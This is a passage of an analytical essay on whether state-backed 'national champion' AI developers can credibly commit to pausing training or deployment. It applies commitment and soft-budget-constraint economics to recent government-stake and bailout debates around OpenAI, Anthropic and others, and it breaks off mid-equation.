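# Can a state-backed national champion AI developer credibly commit to pausing?

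## What would it mean for a state-backed developer to commit to a pause?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, and since 2023 a number of them have published conditions under which they would stop. They usually promise that if tests show a model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, and they cannot yet make the model safe, they will hold it back or stop training stronger ones. Outsiders have some reason to doubt these promises, because stopping costs money and helps rivals, and the company usually decides for itself whether to keep its word. Some developers also have a government that would not let them fail, or many people believe they do. It isn't obvious whether that makes their promises more or less believable, since a government can cover the cost of stopping but can also refuse to allow it.

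### National champions and state backing

A national champion is a firm, private or state-owned, that a government favours because it sees the firm's success as a national interest. According to the OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009), the usual methods are giving state aid, encouraging domestic mergers and opposing foreign takeovers. Its background note finds the case for creating champions weak and attributes many failures to politicised decisions. A government that has picked a champion will tend to see a pause by that firm as a loss to the country.

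State backing is any support that shields a firm from loss. The table lists its forms from weakest to strongest, by how much of a loss the state takes on.

| Form of backing | What the state takes on | Example from an ordinary industry |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable rules | Little directly; rivals and customers pay | South Korea at times shielded the Hyundai conglomerate from foreign competition |
| Contracts | Part of the risk that nobody buys | Brazil gave the aircraft maker Embraer preference in public purchasing |
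| Grants | Part of the costs, even if the product fails | Britain subsidised research to bring about the merger that formed the computer maker ICL |
| Loans and guarantees | Lenders' losses, up to a stated sum | In 1980 the United States offered the carmaker Chrysler up to $1.5 billion in loan guarantees |
| Equity | Losses up to the value of its shares | The French state kept about a third of the energy company GDF Suez after a 2008 merger |
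| Full ownership | The whole of the owner's loss | Britain bought its fourteen largest steel companies in 1967 to form British Steel |
| Expected rescue | Possibly everything, with no stated limit | Investors lent cheaply to the American mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, expecting the rescue that came in 2008 |

Economists call a widely held but unwritten expectation that the state would rescue a firm an implicit guarantee. It comes last because nothing caps it, but the order is rough. A faint rumour of rescue is surely worth less than a signed contract, and a huge contract can matter more than a small shareholding. A firm can also receive several forms of backing at once. The OECD's *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (2024) presents firm-level evidence that state enterprises receive relatively more industrial subsidies than their private competitors,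 and adds that they can also receive favourable treatment in competition law and public purchasing.

In this table, more state support for a firm does not always come with more control over it. A government that owns the firm can replace its board, and one that is a large customer can threaten to leave. But a government that is only expected to step in gives the firm a lot of protection and may have no say over what it does.

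### What counts as a pause

In a training halt, a developer stops building more capable models. In a deployment hold, it stops releasing or running a model that already exists. Pacing slows capability gains without stopping them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is a prominent proposal for pacing.

Companies have promised some of these without the others. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver had conditions only for halting deployment, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the coding start-up Magic had them only for halting development, and Cohere had neither.

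Halting deployment and halting development guard against different dangers, which is one reason to distinguish them. Withholding a model from the public does not prevent someone from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, made this distinction in its policy. It committed to restrict deployment if it could not protect a released model against misuse, and to pause further development if it could not reach the necessary level of security.

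A deployment hold is generally easier to promise than a training pause. The model keeps much of its value, and the company can keep using it internally and training its successor. Outsiders can also see whether a product has gone on sale, but few of them enter the data centres where models are trained. When the government is a customer, a training pause may be the easier promise, because officials might accept a delay to the next model but refuse to lose the one their agencies already use.

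A pause can also be self-imposed by the developer, ordered by a government, or jointly agreed by several developers or governments. The developer can fully promise only a self-imposed pause, because it doesn't control whether a ministry issues an order or its rivals sign an agreement. For the other two kinds, it can at most promise to obey an order if one comes, or to stop if named competitors stop too. So a company might be quite believable when it promises to withhold one model from the public for three months, but not believable at all when it promises to stop training unilaterally for as long as necessary.

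### Credible commitment

A commitment is credible if, when the time comes, those who control whether it is kept will either still find it best to keep it or be unable to break it. The classic account is *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by the American economist Thomas Schelling. Its second chapter, first published as *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), describes how people can gain by giving up their own freedom of choice. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it, so the seller has no reason to believe a buyer who says he won't pay more than $16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 for the house would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than it is worth to him, so he is no longer bluffing.

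Schelling pointed out that the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If everyone with an interest can join the negotiation, the bargaining is as open as it was before the bet. The bet binds the buyer only if the third party is hard to reach or has little reason to agree.

Suppose, to extend Schelling's example, that the buyer has a rich uncle who always covers his losses. The forfeit would no longer deter him from paying $17,000, and a seller who knows about the uncle will hold out for that price. Schelling made a related argument that the right to be sued is really the power to make a promise, and that a contractor with no assets to pay damages may find that nobody will deal with him on the same terms. A state-backed firm can have plenty of assets and much the same trouble if it expects the state to replace any it loses, a condition economists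 call a soft budget constraint.

### Time inconsistency

Schelling's buyer needed a way to prove that he would hold firm. A harder problem, called time inconsistency, can arise when the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the problem its standard form and illustrated it with houses on a flood plain.

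Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hundred families want to build houses. Building on the hill would cost them $2 million more in total than building on the plain. Houses on the plain would need a $10 million levee, and without one a flood will sooner or later do $30 million of damage. The hill is cheapest for everyone taken together, so the government announces that it will never build a levee.

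The families ignore the announcement because they expect the government to protect the houses once they are built. At that point, officials must choose between spending $10 million on a levee and letting $30 million worth of homes wash away. Their earlier announcement doesn't change that choice, so they build the levee. The families save $2 million at a public cost of $10 million.

Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, tell the story with disaster relief instead of levees and follow it to the point where the government gives in. After a flood, the news shows rooftops poking out of the water and the public demands help. Officials who had sworn to pay nothing then pay for all of it, and people start building again.

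Nobody in this story has to be dishonest or short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott were firm on the point: the trouble arises even when the government weighs the whole future and everyone agrees on the goal. Their two-period algebra locates it. Let x₁ and x₂ be what residents do in each period, p₂ the government's later decision (the levee), and S the welfare of society. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how residents respond to policy. Once the second period arrives, x₁ is fixed, and the government picks the p₂ that satisfies

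∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂p₂ + ∂S/∂p₂ = 0.

A plan made beforehand would have one more term on the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂p₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

That term is the effect of the expected levee on the decision to build houses, multiplied by the effect of building them on welfare. Before the houses are built, it is the whole reason for committing not to build levees. Once the houses exist, the term no longer enters the calculation, so the plan made in advance and the choice made later agree only where the term equals zero.

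A promise to pause works similarly. Much of its benefit can come early, as regulators relax, cautious researchers join the company and rivals perhaps feel less hurried. The sacrifice comes later and may never be required. If a safety test does go badly, the company will already have spent heavily on the training run, with a competitor a few weeks behind and customers waiting. Pausing may still do a great deal of good if the danger is real. But the company has already received the early benefits, and the people deciding can tell themselves, perhaps correctly, that the test result is ambiguous.

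The standard remedy is a rule that takes the later decision away from the person who will be tempted to break the commitment. Buol and Vaughan give the example of bank supervisors with full discretion, who might announce that they will close any bank whose capital falls below 5 percent of its assets, then hesitate when one does because closing banks is expensive. Bankers who expect this hesitation let their capital run down. A 1991 law requires American supervisors to act once capital falls below set thresholds. Buol and Vaughan also grant that discretion is valuable when conditions are uncertain, and that officials with a good reputation and some independence from politics can make it work. This weakens the case for a fixed rule in AI, where a developer may have to set its threshold years before anyone knows what a dangerous model will look like.

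### Four questions to ask of a promise

Whether a promise to pause is credible comes down to four questions.

1. Is the trigger observable?
2. Who holds the stop authority?
3. What do they lose by stopping, and by not stopping?
4. Who can undo the commitment, and how fast?

The trigger is the event or test result meant to start the pause. In the policies that METR compared, xAI made deployment conditional on a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. An outsider with access to the test could check that. Microsoft promised to pause if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently mitigate, and only Microsoft can tell when that has happened. In an example from Schelling, the agency running Marshall Plan aid said in 1950 that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. It had never settled the base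 amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. A developer that commits to pacing likewise has to specify the baseline it will go slower than. Even a precise number leaves room for judgement. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that a rule moves discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger.

Stop authority is the power of a named person or body to halt an activity, not just advise against it. Under the OpenAI policy that METR quoted, an internal safety group made recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee made the final decision. Stop authority therefore sat with the person who also answers for the company's growth. Rosenbacke and colleagues add a demanding standard by calling a stop "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has ever used or tested it.

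State backing can reduce a developer's losses from pausing, but also its losses from continuing. A government can pay the wages while the machines stand idle, whereas a private developer that depends on investors' money might not last that long. A government can also cover the cost of fines and lawsuits if the developer continues, or press the regulator to be lenient. Which effect is larger probably depends on the form of backing. If the state pays the developer on delivery under a contract, a pause directly reduces the developer's income, which need not happen if the state holds shares instead.

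A company can usually rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, including any commitment to pause. Anthropic had pledged to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, but in February 2026 it dropped the pledge in favour of more flexible responses (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Schelling's examples of firmer arrangements all put distance or delay between the promise and anyone who could revoke it: a buyer whose board set his price limit and cannot meet again for months, a negotiator bound by a statute while Congress is away, and a bank vault with a time lock. A contract with an outside supervisor would be firmer than a company policy, though Rosenbacke and colleagues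 warn that a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work to another jurisdiction.

### Two promises at once

When a state-backed developer says it will pause, people have to believe both the developer's promise to stop and its government's promise to let it stop or make it stop. Even if the developer is sincere, officials can prevent a pause by threatening its contracts or replacing its managers. They can also order a halt if the developer doesn't intend to keep its promise.

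The chance of a pause depends heavily on which promise the government has made. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer and the government each have an 80 percent chance of keeping their word, independently of each other. If the government has promised only to stand aside, both promises must hold, and the chance of a pause is 64 percent. If it has promised to order a stop whenever the developer fails to pause, and would at worst do nothing, either promise is enough and the chance is 96 percent. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a rival closing in would tempt both the company and the ministry at the same time. If they always gave way together, both figures would be 80 percent.

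A private developer facing the same rivals is also subject to its government, since any state can order a company within its borders to stop. It must satisfy its investors too, and they may dislike a pause as much as any minister would. But its government has less riding on its success, so that government is closer to the third party that Schelling's house buyer needed, someone who holds the bet and has little reason to let him off. A government with a champion would have more reason to release the developer from its commitment, because it would want the developer to succeed.

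## Which AI developers have a government behind them, and how firmly?

No government appears to have promised in writing to rescue a frontier AI developer. Several developers have weaker support in the form of industry-wide subsidies, money from state funds, or a general belief that officials would step in if things went badly. The evidence is most complete for the United States, where most of it concerns OpenAI.

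### OpenAI and the "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance chips for data centres. When the interviewer asked, she confirmed that she meant a federal backstop for chip investment. A backstop is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower can't, so lenders will accept a lower interest rate.

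The idea of government guarantees for OpenAI lasted about a day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on 6 November that the company does "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that lose in the market. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout of AI. Altman had been less categorical in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen released the same week. He said he expected the government to end up as the "insurer of last resort", though not one that writes actual policies. They were discussing a comparison with nuclear power, so he may have meant that the government would cover a catastrophe caused by AI, not a company's unpaid debts.

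Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate banking committee, challenged Altman's retraction in a January 2026 letter that cited OpenAI's earlier requests for federal support (Warren, 2026). In March 2025 the company had asked the White House for tax credits and loans for builders of AI infrastructure. That October it asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, and proposed grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers of parts such as power-grid components. Warren noted that Altman had turned down a guarantee for OpenAI but had not rejected federal support for the industry as a whole, from which OpenAI would gain a great deal.

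Warren is right about that, but a tax credit open to every builder is much weaker backing than a rescue, because it makes data centres cheaper but does little for a firm that has run out of money. She had also asked Sacks in November to promise that no taxpayer money would prop up AI companies. The White House never replied, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

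Officials can easily rule out a rescue before anyone needs one, as they rule out the levee in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example. But Sacks gave a reason for ruling one out. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him as saying that the United States had at least five major frontier companies, and that if one failed, others would take its place. If that is true, the government would lose little by keeping its word, which makes the denial more believable.

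### Talks about a government stake

Altman had also been pitching the idea of making the government a shareholder. He first raised it with the administration in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. The proposal became public in June 2026. On 5 June, President Trump told journalists that the government might take stakes in AI companies and make Americans partners in "this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

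On 2 July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the Trump administration a 5 percent stake. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, that would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Other leading American developers would also hand over 5 percent. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The plan would probably need an act of Congress.

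Officials had not agreed on who would hold the shares. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, a federal scheme of investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. The choice could affect how the government would react to a pause, because losses would be more visible in Trump Accounts than in a sovereign wealth fund, whose balance few people check. If a training halt pushed down OpenAI's value, families would see the loss in their children's accounts and might blame whoever had allowed it.

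Either way, the government would have a vested interest when it decides whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model, a conflict that Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* pointed out. If a pause cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, which is modest by federal standards and probably wouldn't settle a question of national security. Officials might worry more about looking foolish for having invested.

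OpenAI's motive for offering to give away shares is less obvious. Altman says the public should share in the gains from AI. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like an attempt to win political favour. It came while the government was holding up releases of new models. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. The Decoder adds that a government holding shares in a company would have a direct reason to rescue it with public money. If so, the stake could give OpenAI some of the government support that Friar had asked for and Altman had disowned.

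Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in June. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The public fund would get voting rights and board seats, and citizens would receive the dividends. The fund would have even more to lose from a pause than a 5 percent shareholder, but it would also have the votes to impose one. Under either plan, dividends might not arrive for a long time, since the developers spend what they earn. Sacks attacked nationalisation as a step towards merging companies with government.

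Anthropic seems to have stayed out of the talks. Freifeld and Alper quoted a source in Reuters on 2 July who said the company and the administration had not discussed a stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* noted that OpenAI's proposal could name Anthropic without Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic has floated public funds and individual capital accounts in its own policy paper, so it is not hostile to the general idea. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about government stakes.

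On 9 July Altman said the reports of a 5 percent offer contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He didn't say what they were. No agreement seems to have followed, and in early December 2026 the stake was still only a proposal.

### What the government already owns

Washington's existing holdings suggest what terms it might get if it took a stake in an AI developer. *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, a tracker from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, lists thirty deals since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion. The Commerce Department announced seventeen of them, the Defense Department seven, a federal development bank six and the Energy Department two, which adds up to 32, presumably because some deals involve two of these bodies. According to the Washington Examiner's *List*, the Defense Department lent $620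 million to Vulcan Elements, a start-up that makes magnets, and received warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price). Commerce provided another $50 million in return for shares.

The best-known companies on the list make chips, magnets, steel or quantum computers, and none of them trains frontier models. Some of the deals are also not final. Stoll's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* describes letters of intent with seven firms in the AI supply chain, including the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, with terms still to be negotiated.

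Intel is the largest case. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take a 9.9 percent stake for about $8.9 billion, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, valued the holding at $42 billion by July 2026. The government has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. About a third of the shares stay in escrow until Intel meets milestones in a Pentagon chip programme. The deal also removed conditions on an earlier $2.2 billion grant that would have let the government reclaim money or share in profits.

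The U.S. government has billions of dollars invested in Intel but very little say in how Intel is run. A stake in an AI developer on the same terms would give officials a reason to dislike a pause without giving them any new power to order one. They could ask for more control, such as the "golden share" the government got when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. A golden share usually lets its holder veto certain decisions. In an AI developer, it could include the power to stop training, though nobody seems to have proposed that.

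Contracts also tie developers to governments. Anthropic had built its Claude models into classified government systems by early 2026, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* In June there were reports that the National Security Agency, which does electronic spying, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Such an agency has a use for the model whether or not the government owns shares in the company.

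### What a failure or a pause would cost others

A government may also protect a developer because the developer's failure would badly hurt other companies. Warren puts OpenAI's spending commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year, when its annualised revenue in 2025 was $20 billion. The total includes $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle. OpenAI also agreed to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from NVIDIA, which promised to invest $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, so it would be funding a large part of its own sale.

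Other companies have borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, firms such as Oracle and the data-centre operator CoreWeave would still owe that money. A long training halt could also hurt them if OpenAI tried to cut its orders.

Warren estimates that OpenAI's revenue could fall up to $300 billion short of its commitments. She adds the $100 billion in revenue that OpenAI projects for 2028 to $200 billion for each of the following five years, for a total of $1.1 trillion. Her estimate omits the $90 billion that OpenAI expected for 2026 and 2027 combined, which would shrink the gap, and salaries and other costs outside these contracts, which could make it much larger.

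Totals like these can overstate how much a developer is committed to spend. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic halted training and no longer needed the machines, it could leave the deal for about three months' fees, or $3.75 billion. The cost of a pause therefore depends on how many of a developer's contracts have a similar clause.

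### Are these companies too big to fail?

Albergotti argues that the technology industry has no equivalent of a bank whose collapse takes others with it. He sees a technology company as a group of talented people, and thinks its failure is useful because it spreads them to other firms. This nearly happened to OpenAI in 2023, when its board fired Altman and almost the whole staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. His argument is harder to apply to OpenAI now that it has signed $1.4 trillion of contracts, because CoreWeave would still have its debts even if OpenAI's staff moved to Microsoft within a week.

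The opposing view starts from competition with China. Albergotti quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who reasons that if winning the AI race is a matter of national survival, as many American officials describe it, then public money and bailouts are the natural end point. That argument depends on whether a government that needs AI also needs any particular developer. Sacks said it doesn't, but Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks that position is hard to put into practice. His *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* argues that OpenAI has become so entangled with its partners and the stock market that the rest of the industry might not survive its collapse.

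Even so, Leicht doubts that a rescue was ever likely. Governments rescue firms for their jobs or their strategic value, he argues, and OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California, which is not a swing state. A crash would weaken the strategic case, because voters would ask why such an important technology had missed its revenue targets. Other companies could also take over the data centres and chips more easily than anyone could convert a car factory, and AI is unpopular. He thinks OpenAI benefits mainly from the impression that a rescue would come, which reassures investors and makes officials reluctant to withdraw their support. Friar's remark damaged that impression by forcing the White House to deny that a rescue would come.

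Leicht was writing in late 2025, and the case that OpenAI is irreplaceable has probably weakened since. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion by May 2026, so at least one other American company could plausibly take on many of OpenAI's customers.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* that a bailout of AI firms has already begun. It lists federal investments, tax credits for data centres, help with foreign sales and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. "Bailout" seems the wrong word, because the institute defines it as support that prevents a collapse, and most of these measures help a growing industry to grow faster. They do show that Washington wants the industry to expand.

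This suggests that the American government is more committed to the industry than to any one company in it. If so, it might tolerate a pause by a single developer, because the others would carry on. It would find a joint pause by all of them much harder to accept.

### China, France and the Gulf

In China, state help and state control usually come together. The Cairo Review describes a system of "state steering", in which officials influence private developers through Communist Party channels, model registration, government purchasing, partnerships with state-owned enterprises and the allocation of computing power. Local governments also invest. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Zhipu, a Beijing developer, had raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included state-backed funds in Hangzhou. But the Chinese government has reasons to avoid taking full control of developers, because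 the country's best laboratories depend on engineers and entrepreneurs who might leave. It could probably stop a Chinese developer more easily than the US government could stop an American one, but it could also pressure a developer that wanted to stop to keep going.

Smaller countries have fewer developers to choose from. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that the cost of keeping up with the best models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. France's main contender is Mistral, whose 2025 funding round included Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. Sacks could point to five American companies, but France has no obvious replacement for Mistral. That may make a rescue more likely, although a French rescue fund would be smaller.

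The Gulf states invest at home and abroad. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company founded by the developer G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, has already invested in OpenAI, which is still only discussing a stake with the US government.

The table shows how firmly each developer's home government backs it. "Weak" means ordinary contracts or help open to the whole industry, and "moderate" means state investment or help aimed at that developer. "Firm" would require majority state ownership or a written guarantee, and the public evidence doesn't establish either for any developer in the table.

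| Developer | Documented | Inferred | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Industry-wide support; government work; talks on a 5 percent stake, with no deal | Possible rescue, because its partners have borrowed so much | Weak; moderate if investors are right to expect a rescue |
| Anthropic | Industry-wide support; use in classified systems; reportedly no talks on a stake | Agencies that rely on its models might want to keep it alive | Weak |
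| xAI | Industry-wide support; SpaceX owns it | The government's need for SpaceX rockets might protect the AI business too | Weak |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta | Industry-wide support; a federal loan for a power plant that will supply Microsoft | Little need of rescue, since other businesses pay for their AI | Weak |
| Zhipu | Investment from state-backed local funds | Favourable access to computing power and state customers | Moderate |
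| Other Chinese developers | Policies that support private firms and steer them | Help in a crisis, in return for obedience | Weak to moderate, varying by firm |
| Mistral | Investment from the French public investment bank | Rescue, because France has no obvious substitute | Moderate |
| G42 | Joint founder of MGX with a sovereign wealth fund | Rescue by Abu Dhabi | Moderate, possibly firm |

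## Why do rescued firms find it hard to stop?

A firm that expects a rescue behaves differently long before it needs one. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described this in the socialist economies of Eastern Europe, where factories almost never went bankrupt because the state covered their losses. Managers had little reason to ask whether a product was worth what it cost to make, and inefficient enterprises multiplied. Kornai first set out the idea in 1976 and called the condition a soft budget constraint. A firm with a hard budget constraint has to close if it can't cover its costs with what it earns or borrows.

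Most firms' budget constraints fall somewhere between hard and soft. According to Kornai's *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), a firm's constraint is softer the more likely the firm thinks it is that someone else, typically a paternalistic state, will pay for its overspending. The help might be a subsidy, a tax exemption or cheap credit. A firm can therefore have a soft budget constraint without being rescued. OpenAI's constraint may have hardened slightly in November 2025, when the White House ruled out a bailout, although no money changed hands.

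A soft budget constraint also makes a firm respond less to prices. If the price of electricity doubles, a firm with a hard constraint uses less of it, while a firm with a soft one can ask for more money. A failed safety test is also bad news about costs, and a developer that expects help has less reason to act on it.

Kornai (2014), in *The soft budget constraint*, objected to scholars who applied the idea only to bailouts of loss-making socialist firms, since many kinds of organisation can show the same symptoms. Maskin (1996) thought the West's decentralised economies were much less prone to soft budget constraints, but not immune.

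*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) surveys the theory and classifies the causes of soft budget constraints. It distinguishes the firm's expectation of a rescue from the rescuer's motives for providing one. The expectation changes what the firm does today, even if it is mistaken, while the motives determine whether the money arrives. Those motives vary a great deal. Maskin mentions ideology, because socialist governments had committed themselves to full employment.

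Officials can also have personal motives. *Soft Budget Constraints and State Capitalism* argues that bureaucrats who supervise failing state firms keep them going and gamble on a recovery, because giving up would mean admitting their own failure. Suppose a firm has lost 10. If the official closes it, the loss stays at 10 and he is blamed for it. If he keeps it open, it has a one-in-five chance of winning the money back and a four-in-five chance of losing another 10. The average loss is then 16, so closing the firm is better for the public, but only keeping it open gives the official a chance to save his reputation. An official who had argued for buying shares in an AI developer might likewise see a long training halt as an admission of failure.

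### Why a funder finishes a bad project

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, model a funder that refinances a bad project because, by that stage, refinancing pays. Their explanation doesn't depend on political pressures, such as the wish to avoid unemployment, which earlier writers had mostly pointed to.

Suppose an entrepreneur asks a state bank for 10 to start a project. A good project finishes in one period and returns 13. A bad project returns nothing after one period, but if the bank puts in another 10, it finishes in the second period and returns 14. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after it has spent the first 10.

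By then, stopping a bad project means losing 10. Finishing it means spending 20 in total to get back 14, a loss of only 6, so the bank finishes it. The entrepreneur can work this out beforehand. If a finished project is worth 3 to her in pay and reputation, and an abandoned one would leave her 1 worse off, she applies for the money even though she knows the project is bad. The bank loses 6 and she gains 3, so together they end up 3 worse off.

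The bank would like to announce that it never refinances anything, but nobody would believe it, for the same reason that nobody believes the government's promise not to build a levee in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example. Lending can still be profitable. If eight in ten applicants have good projects, and the bank makes 3 on each good project and loses 6 on each bad one, its average profit is 1.2 per applicant. A believable refusal to refinance would drive away the applicants with bad projects and double the profit to 2.4 per original applicant.

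If many small lenders, each with 10 to lend, replace the state bank, the lender that financed the first period has nothing left, so the entrepreneur needs a second lender. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the first lender can make the project more valuable by monitoring it closely, but the second lender can't see how closely the first one monitored. Because the first lender has to share the proceeds, it monitors less.

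The algebra is short. Let R be what a finished project pays if it succeeds, a the probability of success, and ψ(a) the cost of the monitoring needed to reach that probability. A single lender keeps monitoring until

ψ′(a) = R.

If there are two lenders, the second must receive 10/a when the project succeeds, so that it expects to get its 10 back. The first lender therefore monitors only until

ψ′(a) = R − 10/a.

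Each further bit of monitoring costs more than the one before, so the smaller right-hand side means less monitoring and a less valuable project.

Suppose dispersed lenders would recover only 8 from finishing the project. They would not spend another 10 to finish it, so the project would stop halfway. The entrepreneur foresees this too, and she never applies because an abandoned project would leave her worse off. More generally, Dewatripont and Maskin show that different projects get funded under the two systems when the second outlay is smaller than what a single funder would recover and larger than what dispersed funders would recover, as in this example, where 10 lies between 8 and 14.

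In this model, a government is worse than a bank at refusing to refinance because it cares about everyone's welfare. A government that counts the entrepreneur's gain of 3 along with the money would refinance even a project that returned 8, because 8 plus 3 is more than the 10 it would put in. A real government would also count other benefits, such as jobs or an aircraft industry of its own, which was among the reasons European governments gave launch aid to Airbus. Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that soft budget constraints are normal and that hard ones need explaining.

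But hard constraints can also block very good projects that are slow to pay off. Suppose a project would return 40 after two periods, but lenders couldn't tell it from a bad one at the halfway point. Dispersed lenders might refuse to refinance either, so capable entrepreneurs would choose quick, modest projects instead. Frontier AI has needed years of spending ahead of profits, so a patient government may have good reasons for backing a developer.

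### How well the model fits an AI developer

Few frontier developers depend on dispersed lenders, so those lenders are a poor stand-in for the private sector. Google can pay for its AI work out of its other businesses. OpenAI relies on a handful of large partners that would lose a lot if it stopped halfway. A partner with money to spare and a large sum already at stake is in much the same position as the state bank, so a private developer can have a soft budget constraint too. Private backers can still run out of money, though, whereas a government can print it, as Dewatripont and Maskin remark.

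Their model also assumes the first outlay is worthless if the project stops. A paused training run leaves behind chips, buildings and a saved copy of the half-trained model. If those were worth 5 in the example, stopping would lose only 5 while finishing would lose 6, so even the state bank would stop. A short pause should therefore be easier than abandoning a project. But the saved model loses value as rivals improve theirs, so after a long pause it may not be worth resuming.

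In the model, the threat of losing funding deters people who know their project is bad. But an AI developer often doesn't know whether its next AI system will be dangerous until after training it. The threat could still make the developer more careful, and Dewatripont and Maskin say that a version of the model in which effort determines how long a project takes should give similar results.

The threat to stop funding also doesn't deter people who gain even from an abandoned project. Dewatripont and Maskin show that such an entrepreneur applies for funding under either system. This may well describe leading AI researchers, who earn high salaries during the project and can quickly find another job afterwards. Threatening them with prison might not help, because legal threats lose force when the funder needs the same people to finish the work, as Dewatripont and Maskin note in a footnote.

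The economic model doesn't account for danger. A bad project in it is one that loses money for the people who financed it. A dangerous AI system might be very profitable, with most of the harm falling on people who never invested in it, and dispersed lenders would willingly finance it. So a hard budget constraint would discourage wasteful training runs, but it wouldn't by itself make a developer pause a profitable one on safety grounds.

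### Bargains between politicians and managers

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, better information at the start would solve the problem, because a bank that could recognise a bad project would never finance it. In *Politicians and Firms*, Shleifer and Vishny (1994) doubt that ignorance is usually to blame. In Britain, they argue, Labour politicians kept hopelessly inefficient coal mines open largely to keep the support of unionised workers, though everyone in the industry knew which mines were inefficient. They also say that French politicians came up with the Concorde and chose it over an airliner with wider appeal.

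This disagreement matters for AI. Better safety tests would help a great deal if governments let dangerous work continue because they can't recognise it, but would change very little if governments recognise it and want it to continue anyway.

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a politician and a manager bargain over how many unneeded workers the firm will employ and how large a subsidy it will get. Their payoffs are

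politician: B(L) − C(T) + b

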